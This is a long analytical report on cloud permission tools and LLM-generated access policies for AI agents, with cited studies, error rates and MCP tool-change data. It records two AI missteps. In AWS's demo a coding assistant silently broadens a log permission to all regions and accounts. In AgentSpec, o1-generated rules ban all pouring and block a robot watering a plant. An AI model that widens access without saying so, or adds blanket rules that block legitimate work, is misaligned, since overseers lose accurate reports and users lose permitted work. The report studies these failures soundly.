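AWS tells customers that they must review each recommendation, and lists some ways it can be wrong. A backup role that runs at the end of each month can look unused if the tracking period is 28 days. A deployment pipeline may create storage buckets and then do nothing for months, but it still needs its permissions to change or delete them. A disaster-recovery role can also look unused, because ideally it never runs.

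These are the rare actions in the coverage calculation for agent logs, and here too a longer window helps only up to a point. In Security Hub, a separate AWS service for security teams, AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* gives the window as 90 days, which customers can't change. A job that runs once on the first day of each quarter usually runs 91 or 92 days after the previous time, so its permissions can appear on the list of unused ones just before it needs them. Permissions for a job that runs once a year would be on the list for about nine months out of twelve. (Security Hub checks again every 24 hours and withdraws a finding if someone uses the permission, which is no help if someone has already removed it.)

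Google Cloud's IAM recommender works similarly. By default it looks at 90 days of use and suggests replacing a role with a smaller one or removing it. It also uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions an account is likely to need later, and keeps those in its suggestion. This could keep the quarterly job working, but a wrong prediction leaves the account with permissions it doesn't need. The customer still has to decide whether to apply the suggestion, and may find a prediction harder to check than a log.

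### The price of the advice and the price of acting on it

AWS charges $0.20 a month for each role or user its unused-access service analyzes, according to *Monitoring and optimizing the cost of the unused access analyzer*, which suggests that customers save money by excluding some of them. Policy generation from logs is free.

One AWS pricing example is an organisation with 850 roles and users. At $0.20 each per month, the advice would cost $170 a month, or $2,040 a year. If half of the 850 have unused permissions and an engineer takes 20 minutes to check each recommendation, the first round would take about 142 hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $14,000, or seven times the yearly fee. The 20 minutes is a guess, and it is too low if the engineer has to find out who owns a role and whether a yearly job needs it.

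The fee has since become easier to avoid. In May 2026, AWS included unused-access findings and recommended policies in Security Hub at no additional cost (AWS, 2026). Security Hub also creates an analyzer in each account, so customers no longer have to set one up. Use of the advice should rise if price and set-up were what kept customers away, but if the problem was the 142 hours, customers will mostly just receive more recommendations.

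### Indirect signs of use

A few sources suggest that customers don't act on findings. Sonrai Security's *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?* attributes this to uncertainty. Its writer tried the tool, couldn't tell whether an unused permission might be essential in an emergency, and says such questions lead security teams to do nothing. Sonrai sells a competing product, so it has a reason to criticize AWS's free or cheap one. But the explanation is plausible, and AWS's own list of exceptions points to the same uncertainty.

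In 2026, Classmethod published a guide to suppressing the new Security Hub findings. The guide could mean that customers find them a nuisance, but it could equally mean that customers are reviewing them properly, since AWS suggests archiving findings about backup and recovery roles.

The PrivLess study isn't much help here, because we don't know whether the developers had ever seen a recommendation. There is also some evidence that customers do use these tools. AWS has kept extending them for five years, which it probably wouldn't have done if nobody used them, though a company can also add features because its competitors have them or auditors ask for them.

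This evidence is too thin to conclude confidently that customers ignored the advice. It does show that customers who receive the advice still have to make the hardest part of the decision themselves.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

More strikingly, Microsoft stopped selling Entra Permissions Management, which covered Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own. Microsoft had acquired the product with the company CloudKnox in 2021 and made it generally available in 2022 (Miller, 2025, *Entra Permissions Management to Be Retired*).

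In *Important change announcement*, Dadzie (2025), a Microsoft vice president, told customers on 1 April 2025 that sales of the product to most new customers would end that day and that support would end on 1 October. Microsoft later moved the end of support to 1 November to give some customers more time to migrate. Dadzie wrote that the company wanted to focus on its "differentiating areas" and leave adjacent ones to partners. Microsoft recommended a product from another company, Delinea. In a second statement, Microsoft described the decision as strategic. Microsoft did not say in either statement how many customers used the product.

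Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, inferred that the product may not have been widely adopted, because Microsoft ended sales without offering a direct replacement of its own. That is reasonable, since a company with many paying customers for a security product doesn't usually send them to another vendor three years after release. But Miller gives no sales or usage figures. The extra month suggests that at least some customers depended on the product enough to need time to leave it.

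Microsoft also kept part of it in Defender for Cloud, its wider cloud-security product, which still finds identities with high privileges and calculates a "permissions creep index", a score for excess permissions. Weak sales of a separate product could mean that customers wanted this information inside a tool they already had. AWS's decision to put its own findings into Security Hub is consistent with that, as is the success of Google's warning in the Play Console. But someone still has to remove the excess permissions that the score measures.

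### Netflix removed permissions automatically

Netflix built Repokid, an open-source tool that removes unused permissions from AWS roles without waiting for developers to accept a recommendation.

Travis McPeak, who led its development, said in *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018) that even a developer working alone has no reminder or incentive to remove unneeded permissions. In an organisation with hundreds of developers, he said, the security team doesn't know when an application has stopped needing a permission, and manual reviews take time from more urgent work. In the abstract of a talk at the Enigma security conference the same year, he added that developers are rewarded for shipping products, so they use wildcards, if they write a policy at all.

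At Netflix, a new application automatically gets its own role with a standard set of permissions. Bengtson and McPeak say this set covers 90% to 95% of cases, and accept that it gives nearly every application more than it needs. Software then records which permissions the application uses. After a certain time, Repokid replaces the policy with one that leaves out the unused permissions. If developers want a permission back, or need a new one, the security team adds it after a short conversation.

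The conversation can be short because a wrongly granted permission no longer lasts. McPeak reasoned that developers who ask for a permission will either use it or lose it. Automatic removal therefore made it less risky to approve a request. It also dealt with abandoned applications, which nobody patches and whose developers may have left. Once such an application stops using its permissions, Repokid removes them all, so an attacker who breaks in gets a role with no permissions.

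Netflix limited the damage from mistakes in several ways. The documentation for Netflix's *Repokid* says that the tool skips roles less than 90 days old by default, and that a scheduled change becomes eligible to run after seven days. Administrators can exempt roles from changes, commonly because a program that uses the role occasionally does something the usage data may have missed. Repokid stores a copy of each policy it changes, so the security team can restore an earlier version with one command. In the interview, McPeak said that relatively few applications had rarely used permissions, and that these still went through manual review. Netflix was also working on ways for developers to defer or block a change.

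McPeak overstated the result in claiming that this process eventually produces perfect least-privilege policies. The argument was that an application has used every permission that remains, but an application can use a permission it doesn't need, as with the agents that chose an administrator's tool. The documentation also describes Repokid as removing access to unused services, based on data from AWS. With that data alone, a role that reads one S3 file a month would keep its other S3 permissions. In 2018, Netflix was planning to use more data, including which resources an application accessed.

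Repokid itself needs very broad permissions. In every account it manages, it has a role that can delete any role or rewrite its policies. An attacker who took over that role could give any other role full access. Netflix accepted giving a central team this access in return for narrower permissions nearly everywhere else.

The abstract of the Enigma talk, the interview and the slides for a later talk by Bengtson and McPeak, *Netflix's Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*, give no figures on how well Repokid worked. There is no published count of the permissions it removed, the applications it broke or the requests to restore access. The documentation shows that Repokid kept permission counts for each role, so Netflix probably knew at least how many permissions it had removed. Netflix's account of a working system is credible, but it comes from the people who built the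 system, who had every reason to present it well.

Netflix also had conditions that most companies lack, so Repokid never had to handle some of the hardest cases. A central team controlled how developers created roles, and each role belonged to one application, so the role's use showed what that application did. Engineers who needed very broad permissions got separate accounts, where a break-in would do less harm.

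McPeak came to doubt that other companies could copy the approach. In a 2021 post for the security company Ermetic, which Security Boulevard republished, he said that running such tools still took a lot of work, because an organisation's engineers have to learn, update and fix the software. He concluded that companies would prefer to buy a packaged service, and disclosed that he was advising Ermetic, which sold one. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, listed the last change to Repokid's public code as July 2023, though this doesn't show whether Netflix still uses it.

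### A stricter version at Motive

Moolrajani, a security engineer, described a second case at the company Motive. Motive had grown from about 50 engineers who worked on everything to 500 who worked on particular areas, but the larger teams kept using the old roles. Permissions granted for a single task also stayed with everyone who had the role. The policies had suited the company when they were written, so this is direct, if anecdotal, evidence for the sceptics' point about maintenance.

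Motive cut one role for testers from 763 permissions to 286. It removed those for types of resource that nobody in the role used (leaving 618), then the other unused ones (leaving 476), and then 190 that people did use, but rarely. For this last step, Moolrajani scored each permission:

use = (median days used ÷ total days) × (people who used it ÷ people in the role)

Under-use is 1 minus this number, and Motive removed permissions whose under-use was above a threshold. The slides give the threshold as 0.90 in some places and 0.95 in another. Suppose a role has 20 people and the period is 90 days. If all 20 use a permission once a week, for a total of 13 days each, its use is 0.14 and its under-use is 0.86, so it stays. If all 20 use a permission only for the month-end accounts, on three days each, its use is 0.03 and its under-use is 0.97, so Motive's rule would remove it under either threshold,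 even though everyone in the role needs it every month.

The rule risks blocking much more work than Repokid does in order to narrow access. It could suit people, who can ask for temporary access, better than programs, which fail when blocked. Moolrajani recommends automatically writing and enforcing new policies every week, but the slides don't show how much work the cuts interrupted.

### Who acts, who pays and how quickly someone can undo it

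| | Advice from AWS | Automatic removal at Netflix |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A developer or administrator, often after the security team passes on the finding | Software that the security team runs |
| If everyone is too busy | The permission stays | Repokid removes it |
| Who pays for a mistake | The team whose program breaks, and whoever approved the change | The team whose program breaks, and the security team, which has to repair it |
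| How to undo it | Attach the old policy again, if someone kept it | Restore a stored version with one command |
| Rarely used permissions | A reviewer must recognise each one | The security team must exclude the role beforehand |

An administrator can easily undo a change on AWS if the old policy was one of Amazon's standard ones, because it still exists and can be attached again. But if the old policy was inline, meaning it was part of the role itself, AWS instructs administrators to delete it. Anyone who does so without saving a copy will have to rebuild the policy while the program is down.

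A simple comparison shows why this matters. Let *r* be the hours needed to review one recommendation, *p* the chance that applying it without review breaks something, and *b* the hours that each failure costs. Automatic removal takes less work than review if *p* × *b* is less than *r*. With the 20-minute review from earlier:

| Cost of one failure | Automatic removal takes less work if it breaks fewer than |
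|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33% of roles |
| 6 hours | 5.6% of roles |
| 24 hours | 1.4% of roles |

This generously assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. Fast rollback makes automatic removal tolerable even when the usage data are fairly poor. The same reasoning explains the exclusions. A disaster-recovery role might fail only during a disaster, when *b* could be enormous, so almost no error rate is low enough for automatic removal.

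Netflix and AWS's other customers had much the same usage data, since Repokid got its data from AWS. Netflix's advantages were a team with the authority to remove permissions and a quick way to restore them. Without results from either side, we can compare only the designs. But the comparison counts against the idea that a better generator would have been enough, because AWS's other customers could also have a narrower policy calculated for them.

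### Policies for coding assistants

AWS's newest tool, IAM Policy Autopilot, writes an application's permission policy. AWS launched it in November 2025 as a free, open-source program that developers can run themselves or connect to the coding assistant writing the application, such as Claude Code or Cursor (AWS, 2025).

AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot* explains that coding assistants struggle with the details of IAM and sometimes invent permissions. Policy Autopilot infers permissions from the source code by ordinary code analysis, as PrivLess does, instead of having a language model work them out.

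In AWS's demonstration, a developer asks an assistant for a function that uploads encrypted files to S3. Policy Autopilot reads the code and returns a policy that lets the function write to any bucket, use any encryption key in one region of the account, and write logs in that region. It adds encryption permissions to any program that uploads files, in case the program needs them. AWS says these policies prioritize working software over minimal permissions, and recommends removing the excess later with Access Analyzer. That leaves the customer with the same reviews and the same uncertainty about rare actions as the earlier tools did.

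The assistant then changes the policy while putting it into a deployment file. It limits the function to one bucket and one encryption key, which is an improvement. But it also broadens the rule for logs from a single region and account to every region and account. The risk from log-writing is small, but AWS's walkthrough doesn't mention the change, even though it includes a warning elsewhere that assistants may alter a policy and that developers should check the result.

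Policy Autopilot also helps with breakage. If AWS refuses a request during testing, the assistant can have the tool analyse the refusal and propose a specific fix, which it applies once the developer approves. This kind of help led administrators to choose narrow fixes in the experiment with better log messages. Analysing refusals doesn't help with excess permissions, because they never cause a refusal.

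Since the launch, AWS has narrowed the policies the tool generates. In May, AWS announced that the tool could find the names of specific buckets in Terraform files, which developers use to describe the cloud resources they want (*IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation*, 2026). In August, it announced that the tool could also generate policies for deploying those resources (*IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, 2026).

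There is little evidence that people use IAM Policy Autopilot. AWS said in May that Java was among the languages users had most requested, so the tool has some users, but AWS didn't say how many. TypingMind's directory of tools for language models has an entry, *IAM Policy Autopilot*, that lists 357 GitHub stars, which people use to bookmark projects. Repokid had about 1,135 stars in May 2025, nearly two years after its code last changed.

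## Are generated policies narrow enough, and do they let the work finish?

The rates at which a generator grants unneeded permissions and withholds needed ones are informative only together, because it can eliminate either error by always making the other. A generator that grants nothing never over-grants, but every task that needs a permission fails. Granting everything ensures that no task fails for lack of a permission, but lets an attacker who redirects the agent use all of them. Neither the PrivLess counts nor Progent's benchmark results include both rates.

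### Two error rates on the same 100 tasks

Noyan measured over-granting and under-granting on the 100 invented company tasks held back from training. A task counts as over-granted if it gets even one permission it doesn't need and under-granted if it lacks even one it does need, so the same task can count as both.

The test compared three ways of predicting permissions. RoBERTa-large, the small language model that produced the 84.4% figure, was trained on the other 500 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, received only the list of 15 permissions and six worked examples. The third was a simple statistical method based on the words in each task.

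| Predictor | Tasks over-granted | Tasks under-granted | Precision | Unneeded risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | 33% | 43% | 0.765 | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 | 0.63 |

Precision is the share of grants that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. The last column shows the total risk weight of the unneeded permissions granted (3, 2 or 1 each), averaged over the tasks.

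The word-statistics method over-granted on fewer tasks than Haiku, but that comparison is misleading on its own. The method over-granted less often because it granted so little that 43% of tasks lacked something they needed.

Both errors can occur in the same task, so RoBERTa got the permissions exactly right for between 56 and 77 of the 100 tasks, and Haiku for between 47 and 58.

Both language models give each permission a confidence score, and the system grants the permission if the score is high enough. The table above uses a cutoff of 0.7 for high-risk permissions, 0.5 for medium-risk ones and 0.3 for low-risk ones. Noyan tried six settings, including these four:

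| Cutoffs (high, medium, low risk) | RoBERTa: under-granted | RoBERTa: precision | Haiku: under-granted | Haiku: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 10% | 0.697 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.941 | 22% | 0.895 |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for a system that companies could realistically use to block actions. It had to under-grant on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Haiku came closest on under-grants, at exactly 10% of tasks, but about 30% of its grants at that setting were unnecessary. RoBERTa reached the required precision only at settings where it under-granted on at least 21% of tasks.

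If an agent handles 50 tasks a day, RoBERTa's under-grant rate of 21% would interrupt about 10 of them, and Haiku's rate of 11% would interrupt about 5. In each interrupted task, the agent either fails or has to ask somebody for another permission. If each interruption takes five minutes, that adds up to nearly an hour a day with RoBERTa and about half an hour with Haiku.

Noyan prefers RoBERTa as a security control because an attacker can't use a permission that was withheld. This holds only while the policy stays in force. Administrators who couldn't tell which permission was missing often granted all of them, and a user whose agent stops ten times a day has a similar reason to ask for broad access. Granting too few permissions can therefore lead to granting too many, an effect the error rates don't measure.

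The rates are rough because the test had only 100 tasks. An observed 21% is compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 30%, and an observed 11% with one between about 6% and 19%. Haiku might therefore meet the under-grant condition in a larger test, though its precision would still be too low. Noyan worked alone, and a language model generated the tasks. An independent expert who relabelled tasks agreed closely with the original labels, so careless labelling probably isn't a problem. But the training and test tasks come from the same six departments, so RoBERTa may do worse in a department it hasn't seen.

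Permissions to read the database, email and the company wiki accounted for 58% of RoBERTa's over-grants at the cutoffs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the model, because a single permission to read the database covers both harmless and sensitive data. When Noyan simulated replacing the model's decisions about external email with a fixed list, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and under-grants fell from 21% to 18%. The remaining under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no similar fix would remove most of them.

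### Sensible rules that blocked legitimate work

Noyan also wrote three rules by hand from the invented company's written policy. Each rule forbids a dangerous combination of permissions. For example, an agent that can read uploaded files may not also send web requests, because it could then leak those files.

When RoBERTa had already narrowed the permissions, these rules blocked no further tasks. Noyan then removed RoBERTa to simulate an attacker bypassing it. Each agent now held every permission its department was allowed, and the rules blocked legitimate work in three of the six departments.

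| Department | Legitimate tasks | Blocked by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 150 | 9 (6.0%) |
| Security | 90 | 20 (22.2%) |
| Data and Analytics | 90 | 28 (31.1%) |

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need the forbidden combination. All 28 in Data and Analytics needed web requests, and none needed to read an uploaded file. But every department's agents held the file permission by default, so the rule took away their web access. The rule followed from the company's policy, but it depended on which permissions the agent held, not which ones it used. Noyan suggests applying such rules while the agent works, so that they block web access only after the agent has read an uploaded file. Nobody has tested this version yet.

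Exceptions in the company's policy also mattered, such as the one that lets the finance department email outside auditors. When Noyan applied the rules without any exceptions for departments, under-grants rose from 23% to 28% of the test tasks, even with RoBERTa in place.

### The rule that banned pouring

A language model that writes the rules itself can make the same kinds of mistake. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write rules for a self-driving car, a simulated household robot and an agent that runs code. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the robot is about to pour something, the software checks whether the target can safely get wet, and stops the robot if not.

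For the code agent and the robot, Wang and colleagues gave o1 a tenth of the hazardous scenarios as examples and tested its rules on the remaining scenarios. For the car, they gave it only the traffic laws.

| Agent | Hazardous scenarios in the data | Generated rules | Hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 25 | 87.26% |
| Robot | 250 | 10 | 95.56% |
| Car | 8 | 6 | 62.5% |

These rules only forbid actions, so the agent may do anything that no rule catches, and a rule that misses a case permits too much. Some of the generated rules against deleting important system files recognised only the files named in the examples, and a rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle full of wine. A vague instruction, "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", led to the opposite error when o1 turned it into a ban on all pouring, which stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.

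Wang and colleagues also report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the robot's rules. Precision normally means the share of stopped actions that were hazardous, and recall the share of hazardous actions that the rules stopped. But their results table gives 95.56%, not 70.96%, as the share of hazards stopped. If 70.96% is the true recall, the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. If the table is right, they missed about 4%, and it is unclear what the 70.96% measures. The over-grant rate in the best-known result on generated agent rules is therefore uncertain by a factor of about six.

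Hand-written rules did better. They stopped every hazardous robot task, while the robot's completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang and colleagues don't report that rate for the generated rules, a serious gap given the ban on pouring. In the driving tests, the hand-written rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios and the generated rules in five.

### Policies that compile but grant too much

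Larger tests of written policies come from ordinary applications, where a language model also has to turn a sentence into a rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate 372 statements about access into Rego, a widely used policy language. They identify four errors that get past both a compiler and a linter, which is a program that checks code for poor style and common mistakes. The statements in this table are illustrations:

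| Statement | Generated policy | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses may not change prescriptions | Refuses by default, but has no rule against nurses | Nurses can change them if another rule lets all staff do so |
| Managers may read reports for their team | Leaves out "for their team" | A manager can read every team's reports |
| The assigned nurse may read the record | Checks only that the user is a nurse | Any nurse can read it |
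| Doctors may order tests | Gives no answer for anyone else | Some software may treat the missing answer as permission |

All four produce over-grants. Nobody would notice them during normal work, because the nurse who should have access does have it.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared a single direct prompt with a longer process that splits a statement into parts such as the user, action, resource and condition, checks them against a list of permitted terms, writes the policy, and sends any errors back to Claude for repair. The longer process produced correct policies for 50.3% of the statements, and the direct prompt for 15.3%. Much of that gap arose because the direct prompt produced a policy for only 77 statements. On those 77, the longer process got 90.9% right and the direct prompt 74.0%.

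The direct prompt also left out the required owner condition in 3 of 5 policies about people's own records or prescriptions, and the required status condition in 4 of 9 policies about things such as pending orders. It mishandled 5 of 8 prohibitions. The longer process included every owner and status condition and got 7 of the 8 prohibitions right, partly because ordinary code searched each statement for phrases such as "their own" and required a matching condition. This check works only for phrases someone anticipated, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy haven't yet covered others, such as "during business hours".

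Their definition of a correct policy is also weaker than it sounds. A policy had to compile, pass the linter, allow one set of test requests and refuse another, but the software adjusts the requests to fit the policy. If a request that should fail meets all the policy's conditions, the software changes the request so that it no longer does. Suppose a policy wrongly admits all nurses, and a test uses a nurse who isn't assigned to the patient. The software could change the nurse to a doctor, the policy would refuse the doctor, and the test would pass. The software similarly adjusts requests that should succeed, which can hide cases where a policy grants too little access. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to generate the tests separately in future.

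### Reparo's separately written tests

In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one group of models to write policies and another to write the tests. They collected 228 public software projects that use the policy languages Rego, Cedar or OpenFGA. For each project, a model wrote a policy from the code, comments and documentation without seeing the developers' own policy, then repaired it using error messages from the language's validator. A different model then read the same material and wrote test requests, each with an expected answer.

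The bookstore example shows why one document isn't enough to write a policy. According to the documentation, publishers may view their own books. In the code, "own" means that the book's owner field contains the publisher's username. A comment in the code adds that a publisher called Dante may also view one book that belongs to William. A policy based only on the documentation would wrongly deny Dante access to that book.

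| Language | Valid after repair | Decisions that agreed with the tests | Sampled tests that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

Nearly all the policies were valid, but in two of the languages many of their decisions differed from the expected ones. This disagreement is worse than it looks, because a policy that refused every request would have matched the expected decision in between 44% and 59% of the tests. Mostofa and colleagues don't separate wrongly allowed requests from wrongly refused ones, so we can't tell whether these policies were mostly too broad or too narrow.

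The differences between languages probably reflect how complicated the decisions were. In OpenFGA, 82% of the tests depended on at most one condition, while over a third of those in Cedar and Rego depended on six or more. If a model got each condition right 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get only 83% of six-condition decisions right.

Faulty tests caused some of the disagreements, but they would explain less than half even if every faulty Rego test had caused one. Other features of the method could make agreement look too high. A model rechecked a test, and could change its expected answer, only when the test disagreed with the policy, so wrong tests that agreed with the policy were not rechecked. Each model's tests also reached only 56% to 70% of the rules in the Cedar policies. Both models read the same material, so they could have misunderstood it in the same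 way.

The quality of that material mattered a great deal. On twelve Cedar projects, agreement was 91.9% when the model had code, comments and documentation, but 63.8% with code alone and 57.9% with documentation alone. Writing and testing a policy took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57 per project, so policies have become cheaper to write. It is harder to ensure that somebody has recorded what the policy should do.

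Mostofa and colleagues couldn't simply use the developers' own policies as the standard, because between 40.6% and 55.7% of them failed their language's validator. A policy can fail validation even if its rules are correct. In one large monitoring project, the files failed only because a small configuration file was missing.

### Older and newer models

Some of these results are probably out of date. Wang and colleagues used o1, which they considered the best model available in early 2025. Noyan's September 2026 paper used RoBERTa-large, from 2019, and Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy don't name the version of Claude they used. Mostofa and colleagues, however, used 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write policies.

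Newer and larger models are better at producing valid policies. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write Cedar policies, and the definitions they rely on, for 221 tasks. GPT-5.5 produced valid files for 155 tasks on the first attempt and for 199 within three attempts, while Haiku 4.5 produced none.

There is less evidence about whether the policies allow the right requests. In an earlier study that Vatsa and colleagues cite, models rebuilt existing policies. Ordinary models produced a policy that permitted exactly the same requests as the original 45.8% of the time, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did so 93.7% of the time. But when Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, a 2026 model, 200 written requirements and the definitions it needed, only 132 of its policies (66%) matched the reference exactly. These requirements were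 clearer than most real ones, because a language model had written them from complete specifications.

On a related task, Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge whether actions by agent skills exceeded what the user's task required. It flagged 93.10% of the excessive actions, and 93.47% of the actions it flagged were excessive. That is encouraging, but judging one action is easier than predicting every permission a task will need. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests by Noyan or by Wang and colleagues with the strongest models of 2026. Those models would probably do better, but we don't know whether they would meet Noyan's standard.

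### What syntax checks, tests and solvers can catch

Vatsa and colleagues also built AutoCedar, which uses an SMT solver to look for both kinds of error. A language model first breaks the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves each one. Ordinary code combines the approved conditions into limits that define which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. The solver then checks the finished policy against these limits for every possible request.

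In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician shares an album. Her band and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deliberately removed the embargo rule from the policy, the solver found that the policy would wrongly allow a request by the producer to download an embargoed track. Tests would find this error only if somebody had thought to include such a request.

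With GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar matched the reference policy in 178 of the 200 cases, 46 more than the model did alone. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies were wrong because their limits were wrong, even though the solver had proved that the policies met those limits. Sixteen of these policies allowed too much, two refused too much, and one did both. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with human reviewers, who might have caught some of these errors.

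In the album example, such an error can arise if the reviewer approves a condition that the user's role is "band member", which lets a member of any band download the tracks. The solver will still correctly prove that the policy matches this condition.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Misspelt names, mismatched types, unsafe use of optional information | A valid rule that admits every nurse |
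| Tests | Wrong decisions on the requests in the tests | Any request the tests leave out, or a test with the wrong expected answer |
| Solver | Any request, however rare, on which the policy breaks its limits | A mistake in the limits |

Each check compares the policy with a standard, and only the rules of the policy language are already written. For tests and solvers, somebody has to decide which requests the policy should allow.

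It can be hard to tell from files alone whether a policy is narrow enough. In a photo-sharing application in the Reparo study, the developer's policy let one named user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The generated policies let any logged-in user view it, and they were consistent with every test. Mostofa and colleagues treat this as an improvement, and the album's name suggests they are right. But a solver could prove only that the new policy lets more people see the photos than the developer's did. Only the developer knows whether those people should have access.

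## Does a policy written for each task still need maintenance?

Optimists' best answer to the record of neglected policies is to generate a new policy for each task. Old policies went wrong because they stayed in force after the jobs, staff and software they were written for were gone. A policy that software writes when a task begins and discards when it ends has no time to become outdated. The email agent's permission to write to Dana ends with the invoice task, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

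*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that builds on Tsai and Bagdasarian's approach. Its generator writes a new policy for each request, using the request and the tools' documentation.

This answer assumes that tasks end. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions from one task to the next, warns that such an agent can hold a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. If someone asks an assistant to "keep an eye on my mailbox while I'm away", the policy for that task may remain in force after they return.

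### What remains when the task ends

The generator and its inputs also outlast each task. Sapien's generator needs current tool documentation. The generator in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) receives a list of tools and permanent security principles, such as a preference for read-only access. For *Environment Steering* (2026), researchers generated policies for ten tasks, corrected them by hand and used a few as examples for the remaining tasks. Noyan's system depends on a list of permissions, limits for each department and labelled tasks.

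Somebody has to keep all of this correct. The changes in this table are invented:

| What persists | A change | What fails if nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | The email tool gains a "bcc" field | The generator sets no limit on the field, so the agent can copy messages to anyone |
| List of permissions | The company splits "read database" into ordinary and customer data | Every task that needs ordinary data still gets customer data too |
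| Role limits | Refunds move from the support team to finance | Support's agents can still issue refunds, and finance's agents can't |
| Standing rules | The company changes auditors | Agents can email the old auditors but not the new ones |
| Approval settings | The person who approves payments leaves | Requests go to a mailbox nobody reads |
| The generator's prompt and examples | A tool gets a new name | New policies copy the old name and block the tool |
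| The generator's model | The provider retires that version | The same inputs produce different rules, with different errors |

The last row matters even if everything else stays the same. With the same cutoffs, Noyan's two language models withheld needed permissions at very different rates. A company that swapped one for the other would change how often its agents stop work, even if it edited no rules.

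### How often tools change

Most evidence on tools that change concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server, a program that offers tools through this standard, gives each tool a name, a description and a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts.

A server's tools change a great deal over its lifetime. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The researchers also had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers, then tested agents on the results. GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%, even though the agents received the new tool descriptions. Nobody appears to have run the same test on policy generators.

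A company whose agents use a few stable tools may have little to update, because a small share of servers accounts for most changes in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that three-quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed, while the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and only 3.3% changed their description. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 51.1% of servers had changed their description, software packages or network address. That figure is higher because it covers the servers' whole history and leaves out servers that had never published a second version.

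The registry doesn't record tool schemas, so neither study shows how often arguments change. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, installed 604 releases of 39 servers and compared their schemas. They found 1,197 changes to a tool's schema between successive sampled releases. In 580, every old call still worked, so a developer would have had no reason to notice the change. But at least 76 of the 580 added or widened an argument that affects what the agent can do or where data can go. For example, a tool for running commands gained an argument that selects the program that interprets them, and a rule written for one interpreter may not block the same actions in another. A few popular servers accounted for most of these cases, and Ameur and colleagues don't present the figures as a rate for MCP as a whole.

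Ameur and colleagues also checked eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine requests approval again when a tool's schema widens. They propose applying Progent's test for policies to tools, so that a new version needs approval only if it allows something the old one didn't. For the releases they sampled, which span 21 months, that rule would have required approval 645 times, compared with 1,197 times for a rule that requires it after every schema change.

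A per-task generator has an advantage here if it reads the current schema each time, because it can detect and limit the new argument, whereas someone has to edit a standing policy. But a schema doesn't describe everything a tool does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two versions of DBHub, a database tool. In read-only mode, the earlier version ran a command that changed the database, while the later version refused the same command, though the relevant descriptions were the same. A generator that reads descriptions would write the same rule for both versions.

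Kim and Kang also found that a tool can change within a single task. In their test, an agent prepared each call while the tool's default setting was safe, and the tool was updated while the call waited for permission. All 12 calls ran with the new, unsafe default. So even a policy that lasts a few minutes can become outdated if a tool changes.

Such changes may be uncommon over short periods. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools a day apart. Only four tools changed in behavior by more than their normal variation, and three of those belonged to a weather service, whose answers are expected to change.

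### Rebuilding the rules from existing documents

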